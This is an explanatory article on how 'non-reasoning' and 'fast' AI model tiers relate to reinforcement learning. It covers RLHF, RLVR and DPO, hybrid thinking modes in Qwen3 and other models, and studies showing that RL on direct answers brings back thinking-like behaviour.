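# Why non-reasoning and fast AI models are not models trained without reinforcement learning

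## What do "non-reasoning", "fast" and "reinforcement learning" each refer to?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers usually sell several versions at once. Some write out long reasoning before they answer. Others answer immediately, cost less or run faster, and have names such as Instant, Fast, Flash, Haiku or "non-reasoning". These names describe how the product behaves, not how the developer trained it.

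Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training method in which a model produces answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many people first heard of it in connection with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Both models learned through RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. Because of the order of the training stages, most "non-reasoning" products have also been trained with RL, even though its association with o1 and R1 can suggest otherwise.

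### The stages of training and the signal each one uses

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer shows the network the beginning of a passage and adjusts its weights so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

During pretraining, the training signal is the text itself. The model assigns probabilities to words people have already written and generates no text of its own to be scored. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and may well follow a question with more questions.

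All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Wolfe's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes SFT as next-token prediction over a smaller set of high-quality completions, which the model learns to emulate. Either people or another model can write these completions, so a developer who does no RL may still be training a model to imitate one that had a lot of it.

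Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people finding it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. The developer has the SFT model write pairs of answers, asks people which of each pair they prefer, and fits a second network, the reward model, that gives any answer a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Then the RL begins. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to solve

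$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model it started from, and the second term penalises $\pi$ for drifting too far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Each whole answer gets one score, which estimates how much people would like it. The notation $y \sim \pi$ means that the model is scored on answers it generated itself.

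RLHF is older than reasoning models. The machine-learning writer Raschka says in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that it became standard after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which described the training method for the first ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly two years before the reasoning model o1, and had no separate thinking stage.

In RL on verifiable tasks (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A script extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs unit tests. Training samples several answers to each question, updates the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and then repeats the process on the same questions. SFT typically passes over its data once or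 twice, whereas RLVR can make hundreds or thousands of passes over a few problems.

In DeepSeek-R1, this cycle produced the long written working, or reasoning trace, that now defines reasoning models. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) points out that the model was rewarded only for its final answer and format, not for the content of the trace, yet it still learned to write intermediate explanations, backtrack and correct itself. But a script can check an answer just as easily when a model replies immediately. RLVR also did not replace the older method, RLHF, which reasoning models still go through in large amounts, according to Lambert.

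### Does preference optimisation without sampling count as RL?

One common method sits on the border. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a procedure (DPO for short) that learns from the same preference pairs as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. They start from the RLHF objective above, which has an exact solution:

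$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is hard to use directly. Solving it for the reward, however, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

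The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the model and its reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

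The training signal comes from a fixed list of comparisons between answers. Each training step widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Researchers disagree about whether DPO counts as RL. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as "RL-free", while *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on training research agents, calls it "a widely used offline RL method". *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion to the fact that DPO derives from a reward-maximisation problem, which suggests RL, but has no explicit reward function and trains with a classification loss, which suggests ordinary supervised learning. Much of the disagreement is over whether to define RL by its objective, which would include DPO, or by its procedure, which would exclude it.

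The procedure does seem to matter in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two routes produce equally good models under idealised assumptions, chiefly that optimisation is exact and that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions. But it also cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which methods that sample fresh answers perform better. The explanation best supported by its controlled experiments on summarisation is that judging an answer is often easier to learn than writing one, so learning a reward model first narrows the search for a language model that writes good answers.

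DPO also differs from RLHF and RLVR in whose answers the model learns from. DPO does not depend on how the samples were produced, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, so another model may have written all of them. In RLHF and RLVR, the model learns from its own attempts. Developers can reduce this difference considerably by using the model's own attempts for DPO too. *OffSeeker* sampled several attempts at each task from its SFT model, used a strong language model to score them, and paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. This is almost the same as one round of the RL cycle with a different loss at the end. Other teams run DPO on new samples throughout training, a variant that Lambert calls online DPO.

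It is clearer to use "RL" only for training that scores a model on its own fresh answers, and to name DPO separately. Developers do not always do this. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* makes sense as a title only if "RLHF" can name a goal reachable without RL, so when a company says only that it "used RLHF", there is some doubt about the method. The distinction hardly matters to somebody who wants a model that only predicts, because DPO also moves probability away from what people would be likely to write and towards what a judge preferred.

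### Five things a "fast" label can name

In some products the label means that thinking is off. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* lists a reasoning effort called "none" for three models: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The customer sets the effort for each request, so the same model can use "none" for one request and the maximum for the next. ChatGPT has a slider for the same purpose. For paying users who select GPT-6, the Instant, Medium, High and Extra High settings all use GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

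At low effort, the model still thinks, but for less time. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the family, has no "none" setting, and OpenAI tells developers to use "low" instead. Effort levels are also not comparable across models. Astra at Low can outperform Sol at High, according to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*.

A fast model may also just be a smaller one. Raschka describes the GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 as three sizes, each with five or six effort settings, so a buyer picks the size and the effort separately. The two are easy to confuse on ChatGPT's free plan, where users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the family, both for instant replies and when they press "Think". For paying users, "Instant" refers to a different model, and OpenAI offers both models with thinking as well.

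A non-reasoning model can also be a separately trained chat model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, are two releases with different post-training. Lambert compares their replies to a request for a short poem about a goldfish: V3 simply writes the poem, while R1 first writes several paragraphs about bowls, sunbeams and rhyme schemes. GPT-5.2 Instant also appeared to be a separately trained chat model, because in February 2026 it had its own name in OpenAI's developer interface, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* described it as "the model without reasoning steps". But a separate name is only weak evidence of separate training, and it is no evidence of whether the model was trained with RL.

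Finally, "fast" can refer only to how a model is served. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, fast mode "runs the same model with a faster inference configuration" and produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at a higher price. The *Fast mode* page for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lists the option for Fable 5.2 and several Opus models but not for the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku tiers, so the Anthropic models with a "fast" switch are the large, expensive ones. OpenAI also sells its highest speed, Ultrafast mode, for GPT-6 Astra, a model whose thinking cannot be turned off.

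Only one of these five meanings, the separately trained chat model, concerns training. In that case, readers can tell from the label that the training differed, but not how.

### Two properties that vary independently

Raschka defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace. A non-reasoning model may still show steps inside its answer, but it does not write a separate trace first. Whether a model writes such a trace is separate from whether its developer used RL, and released models include all four combinations.

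| | RL in its own training | No RL in its own training |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes a reasoning trace** | DeepSeek-R1 | K2-V2 |
| **Writes no reasoning trace** | Kimi K2 | Tülu 3, SFT checkpoint |

K2-V2 is an open 70-billion-parameter model from December 2025. Lambert lists it with SFT as its only post-training and three levels of thinking effort. It learned to write reasoning traces by imitating examples. An RL-trained model may have written those examples, since the term "SFT-only" doesn't specify their source. DeepSeek made a set of smaller models this way, by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, went through a joint RL stage but answers without thinking first.

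*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT (partly on synthetic data), then DPO, then RLVR, a term the paper introduced. It is a useful example because the institute released the checkpoint from every stage. The SFT checkpoint belongs in the bottom right of the table. The final model, which had RLVR, would fit in the bottom left as well as Kimi K2 does, because it is also a chat model with no thinking mode.

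### The mistaken inference

Written out in full, the reasoning that leads from the label to the wrong conclusion has three lines:

1. This model does not reason.
2. Reasoning comes from reinforcement learning.
3. So this model had no reinforcement learning.

The problem is in the second line. It is roughly true as history, because OpenAI and DeepSeek used RL to get their models to write long reasoning traces. But the conclusion follows only if RL always produces a model that writes such traces. Kimi K2, the final Tülu 3 and the original ChatGPT were all trained with RL and don't write them, so the absence of traces doesn't show that a model was trained without RL.

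"Does not reason" can describe a model or how a model handles a single request. When a ChatGPT subscriber picks Instant, GPT-6 Sol answers quickly, and when the same subscriber picks Extra High, it thinks at length. Changing this setting does not change how the model was trained.

The label "non-reasoning" does not reliably mean that a model had RLHF but no RLVR. Tülu 3 had RLVR in November 2024, two months before R1 appeared, and remained an ordinary chat model. The distinction is a fair description of how the first reasoning models differed from their predecessors, and Raschka has said something close to it. When a reader asked him why OpenAI labels GPT-4o "non-reasoning" if it had been through SFT and RL, he replied that OpenAI had shared no details but that GPT-4o very likely had RLHF, as almost all models did, and that the main difference in reasoning models was the additional RLVR.

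The reader's question is the closest thing to a recorded case of the mistake. The reader assumed that a model trained with RL should count as a reasoning model. They knew that GPT-4o had probably been trained with RL, so the label puzzled them, but someone who trusted the label would have concluded that GPT-4o had no RL. People could also make the mistake by misquoting a careful statement. In the spring of 2025, Raschka called GPT-4.5 a conventional model, meaning one trained "without explicit reinforcement learning for reasoning". Without the words "for reasoning", the phrase would mean that GPT-4.5 had no explicit RL at all. Nobody prominent seems to have defended the full three-line inference in print, so it is best treated as an inference that the labels make easy rather than a position with known supporters.

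### Why it matters to people who want a predictor

Some AI safety researchers would like to build powerful systems that make predictions without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with calibrated probabilities. It argues that training a system by rewarding the results of its actions, as RL does, can give it goals that nobody intended. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how much useful and safe work people could get from a language model that really is a predictor, by choosing the text it has to continue. It treats as uncertain whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF.

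A practical objection to both proposals is that no company would sell such a model. If the Instant and Flash tiers were models without RL, their popularity would be a strong reply, since many people would already be using near-predictors every day and finding them good enough. If those tiers have been through RL like the slower models, their popularity is evidence of demand for quick and cheap answers, and a company would still have to find customers for a predictor-only model.

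## What happens in a hybrid model when thinking is switched off?

A hybrid model has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode that use the same weights. Switching thinking off changes the model's input text, which leads it to produce a different kind of answer. ChatGPT's Instant setting and xAI's Grok 4 Fast each also depend on a single model that can answer in more than one way. Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, is easier to study because its weights and prompt format are public.

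### An empty thinking block

A chat model receives a conversation in a fixed format, called the chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. In Qwen3's thinking mode, the template stops at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model writes an opening tag, a reasoning trace, a closing tag and the answer. When a developer turns thinking off, the template adds both tags, with only blank lines between them. The model continues from after the closing tag, so it goes straight to the answer. Users can also turn thinking on or off by typing a short flag in a message, and according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model follows the most recent flag in the conversation.

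The empty block takes up four tokens. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced how those tokens affect the rest of the answer in Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The model has 1,152 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. About 90% of them place less than 1% of their attention on the empty block, and only seven place 10% or more.

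The team then left the prompt unchanged but blocked attention to the four tokens in the 5% of heads that attended to them most. This moved the model's activations 78% of the way towards thinking mode, measured along the average difference between the two modes' activations on the same text. It also closed 72% of the gap between the two modes' next-token probabilities. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads produced a shift of about 3% on either measure. So, at least on the recorded answers used for this test, keeping Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode depends mostly on a small group of heads reading four tokens.

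The same measurements suggest that the opening of an answer matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues compared the two modes' predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 17 to 20 nats at the first token of a recorded non-thinking answer, but averaged only 0.02 to 0.03 nats over the tokens that followed. Once the text has begun as an answer, the network predicts much the same next token in either mode, although small differences can add up over thousands of tokens.

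Turning thinking off lowers scores far more on some tasks than on others. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the largest Qwen3 model scores 85.7% with thinking and 40.1% without. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, its score falls from 70.7 to 35.3. But on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding open-ended chat requests, it scores 95.6 with thinking and 96.1 without, and its score for following precise instructions hardly changes. If those benchmarks are a fair guide, a company can answer most everyday questions in non-thinking mode without customers noticing much drop in quality.

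### Where RL enters Qwen3's training

The two flagship models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through four stages of post-training. Two of those stages used RL, one of them after the model had acquired its non-thinking mode.

| Stage | Method | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start | SFT | Long worked solutions written by an earlier reasoning model |
| 2. Reasoning RL | **RL** on verifiable tasks | The model's own attempts at 3,995 problems |
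| 3. Thinking mode fusion | SFT | A mixture of thinking and non-thinking answers |
| 4. General RL | **RL** with several kinds of reward | The model's own answers to more than 20 kinds of task |

The first stage taught the model the general form of a reasoning trace. Qwen's developers selected problems with checkable answers and discarded those that an older chat model could already solve without working through them. They had QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, write solutions, and filtered out wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed ones. They kept this stage short so that the model would have room to improve during RL.

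The second stage used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an RL method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The larger flagship's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps. At this point the model could think at length, but it had no separate non-thinking mode.

Qwen3's developers added the non-thinking mode in the third stage of training, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the stage-two model on both thinking and non-thinking answers. For the thinking examples, they sampled solutions from the stage-two model and kept the good ones, so that fine-tuning would not damage what the model had learned through RL. The non-thinking examples covered coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other tasks. Qwen3's direct answers therefore come from weights that had already been through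 RL on hard reasoning problems.

The fourth stage applied RL again, on a wide range of tasks. Programs scored some answers, an older Qwen model compared others with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored open-ended ones. The model was also rewarded for following the thinking switch, which required it to produce answers in both modes. The non-thinking mode was therefore trained with RL directly, in addition to inheriting the effects of stage two.

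Scores from before and after the fourth stage show what it did to non-thinking answers. These are for Qwen3-32B:

| Test, in non-thinking mode | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Qwen's internal test) | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 28.5 | 31.0 |
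| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 86.7 | 85.7 |

The gains are largest in tool use and instruction following, and small in mathematics and programming. The model also became more reliable at switching modes. In a test with flags scattered through long conversations, its score for answering in the right mode rose from 88.7 to 98.9. The model in the middle column had already been through RL in stage two, so the table shows only what the last stage added. The total effect of RL on non-thinking answers could be larger.

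Qwen's models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and one larger model, learned both modes by distillation from the flagships instead of going through all this training, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also explains. This matters because nearly all the experiments below use these smaller models.

Later in 2025, Qwen split the hybrid into two models, Qwen3-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-Thinking-2507, and described the Instruct model as the updated version of the old non-thinking mode. A customer who used "non-thinking Qwen3" before and after the change would have moved from a setting to a separate model, with little in the description to show the difference.

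### RL that trains both modes at once

A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters from the South Korean company SK Telecom, acquired its two modes in a different order. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from one pretrained checkpoint and fine-tuned two copies of it separately, one on 4.6 million examples with reasoning traces and the other on 2.9 million direct answers. It then averaged the weights of the two copies:

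$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = 0.8\,\theta_{\text{thinking}} + 0.2\,\theta_{\text{non-thinking}}.$$

The merged model worked reasonably well but confused the modes. For instance, it could leave a thinking tag unclosed or write long deliberations when it should have answered directly. SK Telecom reduced these errors with more SFT on prompts each paired with both a thinking and a non-thinking answer.

RL came last. The company made two copies of every training instruction, one with a marker for thinking and one with a marker for answering directly, and treated them as separate training examples. The reward for an answer was

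$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 0 for proper use of the thinking tags and −1 for misuse. A correct answer with broken tags therefore earns nothing. This is an unusually clear disclosure: SK Telecom scored direct answers under the same rule as thinking answers.

A.X K1's RL prompts all came from instruction following. RL trained its direct answers to instructions, while the model learned to write mathematical reasoning traces by imitation. This also contradicts the common view that RL produces the thinking mode and imitation produces the quick one. In non-thinking mode, A.X K1 scores 44.3 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The two larger-budget models in SK Telecom's comparison score 37.8 and 36.7, although they beat A.X K1 on most other tests. The IFBench result is consistent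 with RL having improved instruction following, but a comparison between whole models cannot isolate the effect of one training stage.

Many current products offer a range of reasoning efforts instead of two modes. One way to do this is to interrupt the model's reasoning. Qwen3 lets a developer limit the length of the reasoning trace. When the trace reaches the limit, software cuts it off and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now. The model then answers from the reasoning it has done so far. The Qwen team did not train this ability directly and reports that it appeared once the model had learned both modes.

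A model can also learn during RL to adjust its thinking effort. On July 15, 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weights model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *Inkling* (2026) lists controllable thinking effort among the model's main features. A system message, an instruction placed before the conversation, sets the effort. The company's documentation gives a default of 0.9, a high setting. According to Raschka, the training that makes the message effective includes a penalty for every token the model writes.

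A little arithmetic shows how such a cost can teach a model to think for longer or shorter. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token costs $c$ points. An answer of $n$ tokens with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected reward of

$$p - cn.$$

If the per-token penalty $c$ is 0.0001, another thousand tokens of thinking increase expected reward only when they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. If $c$ is 0.00001, the threshold is one percentage point. When training pairs a high penalty with messages that ask for low effort, and a low penalty with messages that ask for high effort, the model earns the most reward by adjusting the length of its thinking to the message. RL has then specifically trained the model to give short replies at low effort.

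Inkling's thinking settings run from "none" to "max", according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Thinking Machines began post-training with SFT on text from other open-weights models, including Kimi K2.5. Raschka reports that it then used most of its post-training compute for RL, with more than 30 million sampled attempts. A customer who chooses "none" still gets an answer from the weights produced by all of this training.

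### Reasoning outside the thinking block

An empty thinking block prevents the model from writing a separate trace, but the model can still work through a problem inside its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested how often this happens by giving Qwen3-8B three sets of problems with thinking off and counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to appear when a model checks or revises its work. They compared the counts with those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size from the previous generation.

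With thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B wrote 646 reflection words across its answers to MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, while the older model wrote none. On AIME 2024 the counts were 184 and zero. Qwen3-8B also wrote longer answers to the AIME problems, averaging 4,062 tokens compared with the older model's 1,729, and solved 24% of them compared with 7%. But in thinking mode Qwen3-8B wrote 83,703 reflection words on MATH500, so turning thinking off removed more than 99% of them.

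Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge whether the non-thinking answers contained reasoning. It labeled 92% to 100% of them as containing "implicit reasoning", depending on the model and the test. That figure is less striking than it looks because the category includes any step-by-step working in the visible answer, and a prompt shown in their paper asks the model to reason step by step.

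Comparing Qwen3-8B with an older chat model doesn't show why the two differ, because the whole training process changed between generations. In a better-controlled experiment, the same team fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, separately on three sets of 80,000 examples: only thinking answers, only direct answers, and a mixture of the two. On MATH500, the version trained only on direct answers solved 53.1% of the problems, averaged 430 tokens per answer and never used a reflection word. The hybrid version, trained on the mixture, solved 77.4% with thinking turned off, averaged 2,971 tokens and used 64,622 reflection words.

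Thinking examples can change a model's direct answers a lot, even when the training data clearly marks the two modes. This experiment used no RL, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the thinking examples. The hybrid was therefore imitating the traces of an RL-trained model, and some of that behaviour appeared in its direct answers. The effect is also inconsistent. On AIME 2024, the same hybrid wrote only one reflection word in non-thinking mode and scored 5.0%, compared with 2.3% for the version trained only on direct answers.

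Better training reduces the overlap between the two modes. Wang and colleagues got shorter direct answers by using more data, raising the share of direct examples, and training the model on thinking first and on both modes afterwards. Qwen also trained in that order. With 20,000 examples, this two-step order cut the average direct MATH500 answer from 2,214 tokens to 870. Taking the thinking and direct examples from different questions also helped. SK Telecom instead trained A.X K1 on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so developers have not settled on one method. Wang and colleagues' combined method reduced the number of times "wait" appeared on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522, which is a big improvement but not a complete separation of the modes.

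### RL on direct answers brings thinking back

Researchers often apply RL to the non-thinking mode alone, hoping to get a model that is both fast and accurate. Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train three released Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, always with the empty thinking block in place. At each step they sampled five answers to each of 256 problems and based the reward only on whether the final answer was correct. They then tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024.

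The extra training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in non-thinking mode from 0.17 to 0.43. Before that training, the model scored 0.74 in thinking mode. Its non-thinking answers also grew from an average of 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the number of reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13, still far below the 120 to 130 in thinking mode.

Longer answers with more checking might simply be better answers, so the team also used the original model as a judge of style. For an answer of $n$ tokens, they compared the probability that the original model gave each token $y_t$ after the thinking prompt with its probability after the non-thinking prompt, given the same earlier tokens in both cases, and averaged the logarithm of the ratio:

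$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P_{\text{thinking}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{non-thinking}}(y_t)}.$$

A higher score means the text looks more like something the original model would write while thinking. In 94% of comparisons, an answer from the RL-trained 8B model scored higher than an ordinary non-thinking answer, where 50% would mean no difference. The model's activations had also moved 56% of the way from the original non-thinking mode to the original thinking mode. The two smaller models changed in the same direction but by less.

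*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) found the same drift in a broader set of models and training methods. Liu and Honavar trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid from another developer, in non-thinking mode with GRPO, SFT, or self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. They tested the models on 120 problems from recent mathematics competitions. During GRPO training, the average activations of Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode moved 66% of the original distance between the modes, while those of its thinking mode moved only 10%, and the two modes ended up closer together.

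Both teams call this "thinking leakage". The drift alone does not prove that thinking behaviour causes the higher scores, because RL could have taught the models new problem-solving methods that only look like thinking. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers changed the models' activations directly.

### Steering and patching

Activation steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Liu and Honavar obtained their list by averaging the activations of the original model in each mode and subtracting the non-thinking average from the thinking average. If $v$ is that difference and $h_t$ the activations at token $t$ in one of the middle layers, the intervention is

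$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + a\,v,$$

where $a$ sets its strength. At $a = 1$ it adds the full average difference between the modes. The prompt still contains an empty thinking block, and the model has had no extra training.

At the best strength, steering the original models gave 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain of the best trained version and closed roughly 70% of the gap between non-thinking and thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues used a similar method to raise Qwen3-8B's non-thinking accuracy from 0.19 to 0.60, although a quarter of the answers then ran into the length limit. The original models evidently already had the ability to solve these problems, and steering was enough to bring it out.

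Steering does not imitate training exactly. For each point of accuracy gained, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reflection words and similar markers as training did. It shows that more thinking-like activations *can* produce the gain. To show that the trained models actually rely on them, Liu and Honavar ran the intervention in reverse: they measured how far training had moved each model along $v$ and subtracted that amount while the model wrote. The share of the gain that then disappears is

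$$\lambda = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{reversed}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy in non-thinking mode. Across nine trained versions, $\lambda$ ranged from 42% to 79%. It was close to half for the versions trained with GRPO and somewhat higher, around 60%, for those trained with SFT.

The accuracy loss seems to depend on which direction is subtracted, rather than on tampering with activations in general, because subtracting a random direction made almost no difference. Two of the trained versions also support this. Their training had gone badly and moved them away from thinking mode, so the same procedure pushed their activations back towards thinking, and their accuracy went up. The intervention did make some answers repeat themselves, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers counted only answers that ended normally.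 The range of 42% to 79% covers only versions that had improved and had moved towards thinking mode, so it is not an average over everything the researchers trained.

Zhu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They ran the original and the RL-trained Qwen3-8B side by side on the same text. While the RL-trained model wrote an answer, they replaced a small part of its activations at nearly every layer with the corresponding part from the original. The part they replaced had eight dimensions, out of about four thousand, which they chose because those dimensions best separated thinking from non-thinking mode in the original model. In symbols,

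$$h_{\text{RL}} \leftarrow h_{\text{RL}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{RL}}),$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the eight directions. Everything outside them stays as RL left it.

In this experiment, the original model scored 0.189 and the RL-trained model scored 0.411. The patch lowered the RL-trained model's score to 0.244, removing 75% of the gain. Copying the same eight dimensions the other way, from the RL-trained model into the original, transferred 50% of the gain. Patching eight random dimensions had little effect in either direction. Patching eight dimensions that carry a lot of the activations' general variation, regardless of mode, removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%.

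The 75% figure is imprecise because each condition had only 180 answers, two for each of 90 problems. If those answers are treated as independent, the drop of 16.7 percentage points has a standard error of about five points. The true share of the gain could plausibly be well below or above three quarters, though "most of the gain" is a fair reading.

It is also unclear why the two teams found different shares for the same model and RL method, about half in one case and three quarters in the other. Part of the reason is presumably that eight dimensions capture more than one. But when Zhu and colleagues patched a single direction, they removed only 22% of the gain, far less than Liu and Honavar did with theirs. Zhu's team derived the single direction from identical text that the model read after two different prompts, whereas Liu and Honavar compared text that the model had written in each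 mode, so their direction also reflects differences in what it wrote. Choices like these affect the size of the share, but the finding that thinking behaviour contributes a large part of the gain does not seem to depend on them.

The rest is harder to interpret. Liu and Honavar warn that whatever survives their intervention is not necessarily a new skill, because a single direction may miss some of the leakage. One result from the other team suggests that little of it is new. Without any more training, they multiplied the change that RL had made to the weights. Tripling the change brought non-thinking accuracy to 0.72, just below the original model's 0.74 in thinking mode, and no multiple they tried went higher. About half of the answers at that multiple contained a closing thinking tag near the end, almost exactly where thinking mode would put it, even though the template had already closed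 the thinking block. The original model had never produced this tag in 1,260 non-thinking answers.

### Why rewarding correct answers has this effect

The reward depended only on the final answer, not on whether the model thought first. Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in how GRPO assigns credit. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If only one of five answers is correct, that answer gets a weight of +1.79 and each wrong one gets −0.45. If four are correct, each gets +0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

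When the team sampled answers from the original model in non-thinking mode, the correct answers to a question looked slightly more like thinking than the wrong ones did. The difference was only 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points on their measure, but correct answers scored higher at every level of difficulty. A single training step with the answers' real weights moved the activations a little towards thinking mode. When the team shuffled those weights among the answers to each question, the activations moved slightly the other way. RL seems to have reinforced checking one's work a little at a time, because answers that included it were more often correct.

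If a developer uses RL to make quick answers more accurate, the answers will probably contain more deliberation, unless the reward also penalises length. The model can still be labelled "non-thinking" because its separate thinking block remains empty.

### The missing comparison with a base model

Comparing the non-thinking mode with the base model it came from would be the most informative experiment for somebody who hopes to use that mode as a predictor. Neither leakage study does this, so neither measures how far the original non-thinking mode had already moved from simply predicting text. Both start from released hybrids that had already been post-trained, and measure how much of an additional gain comes from behaviour those models already had.

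The Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer used in these studies learned by distillation from the flagships, so the researchers' RL was the first applied directly to their weights. The thinking behaviour that resurfaced had been copied from RL-trained teachers. In Liu and Honavar's experiments, SFT in non-thinking mode also caused leakage, and at the same accuracy it moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards thinking as GRPO did. Leakage is therefore better evidence that the two modes share mechanisms than that RL in particular is responsible.

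Wang and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model comes closer to what is needed because it starts from a base model. But it compares two fine-tuned versions with each other and involves no RL.

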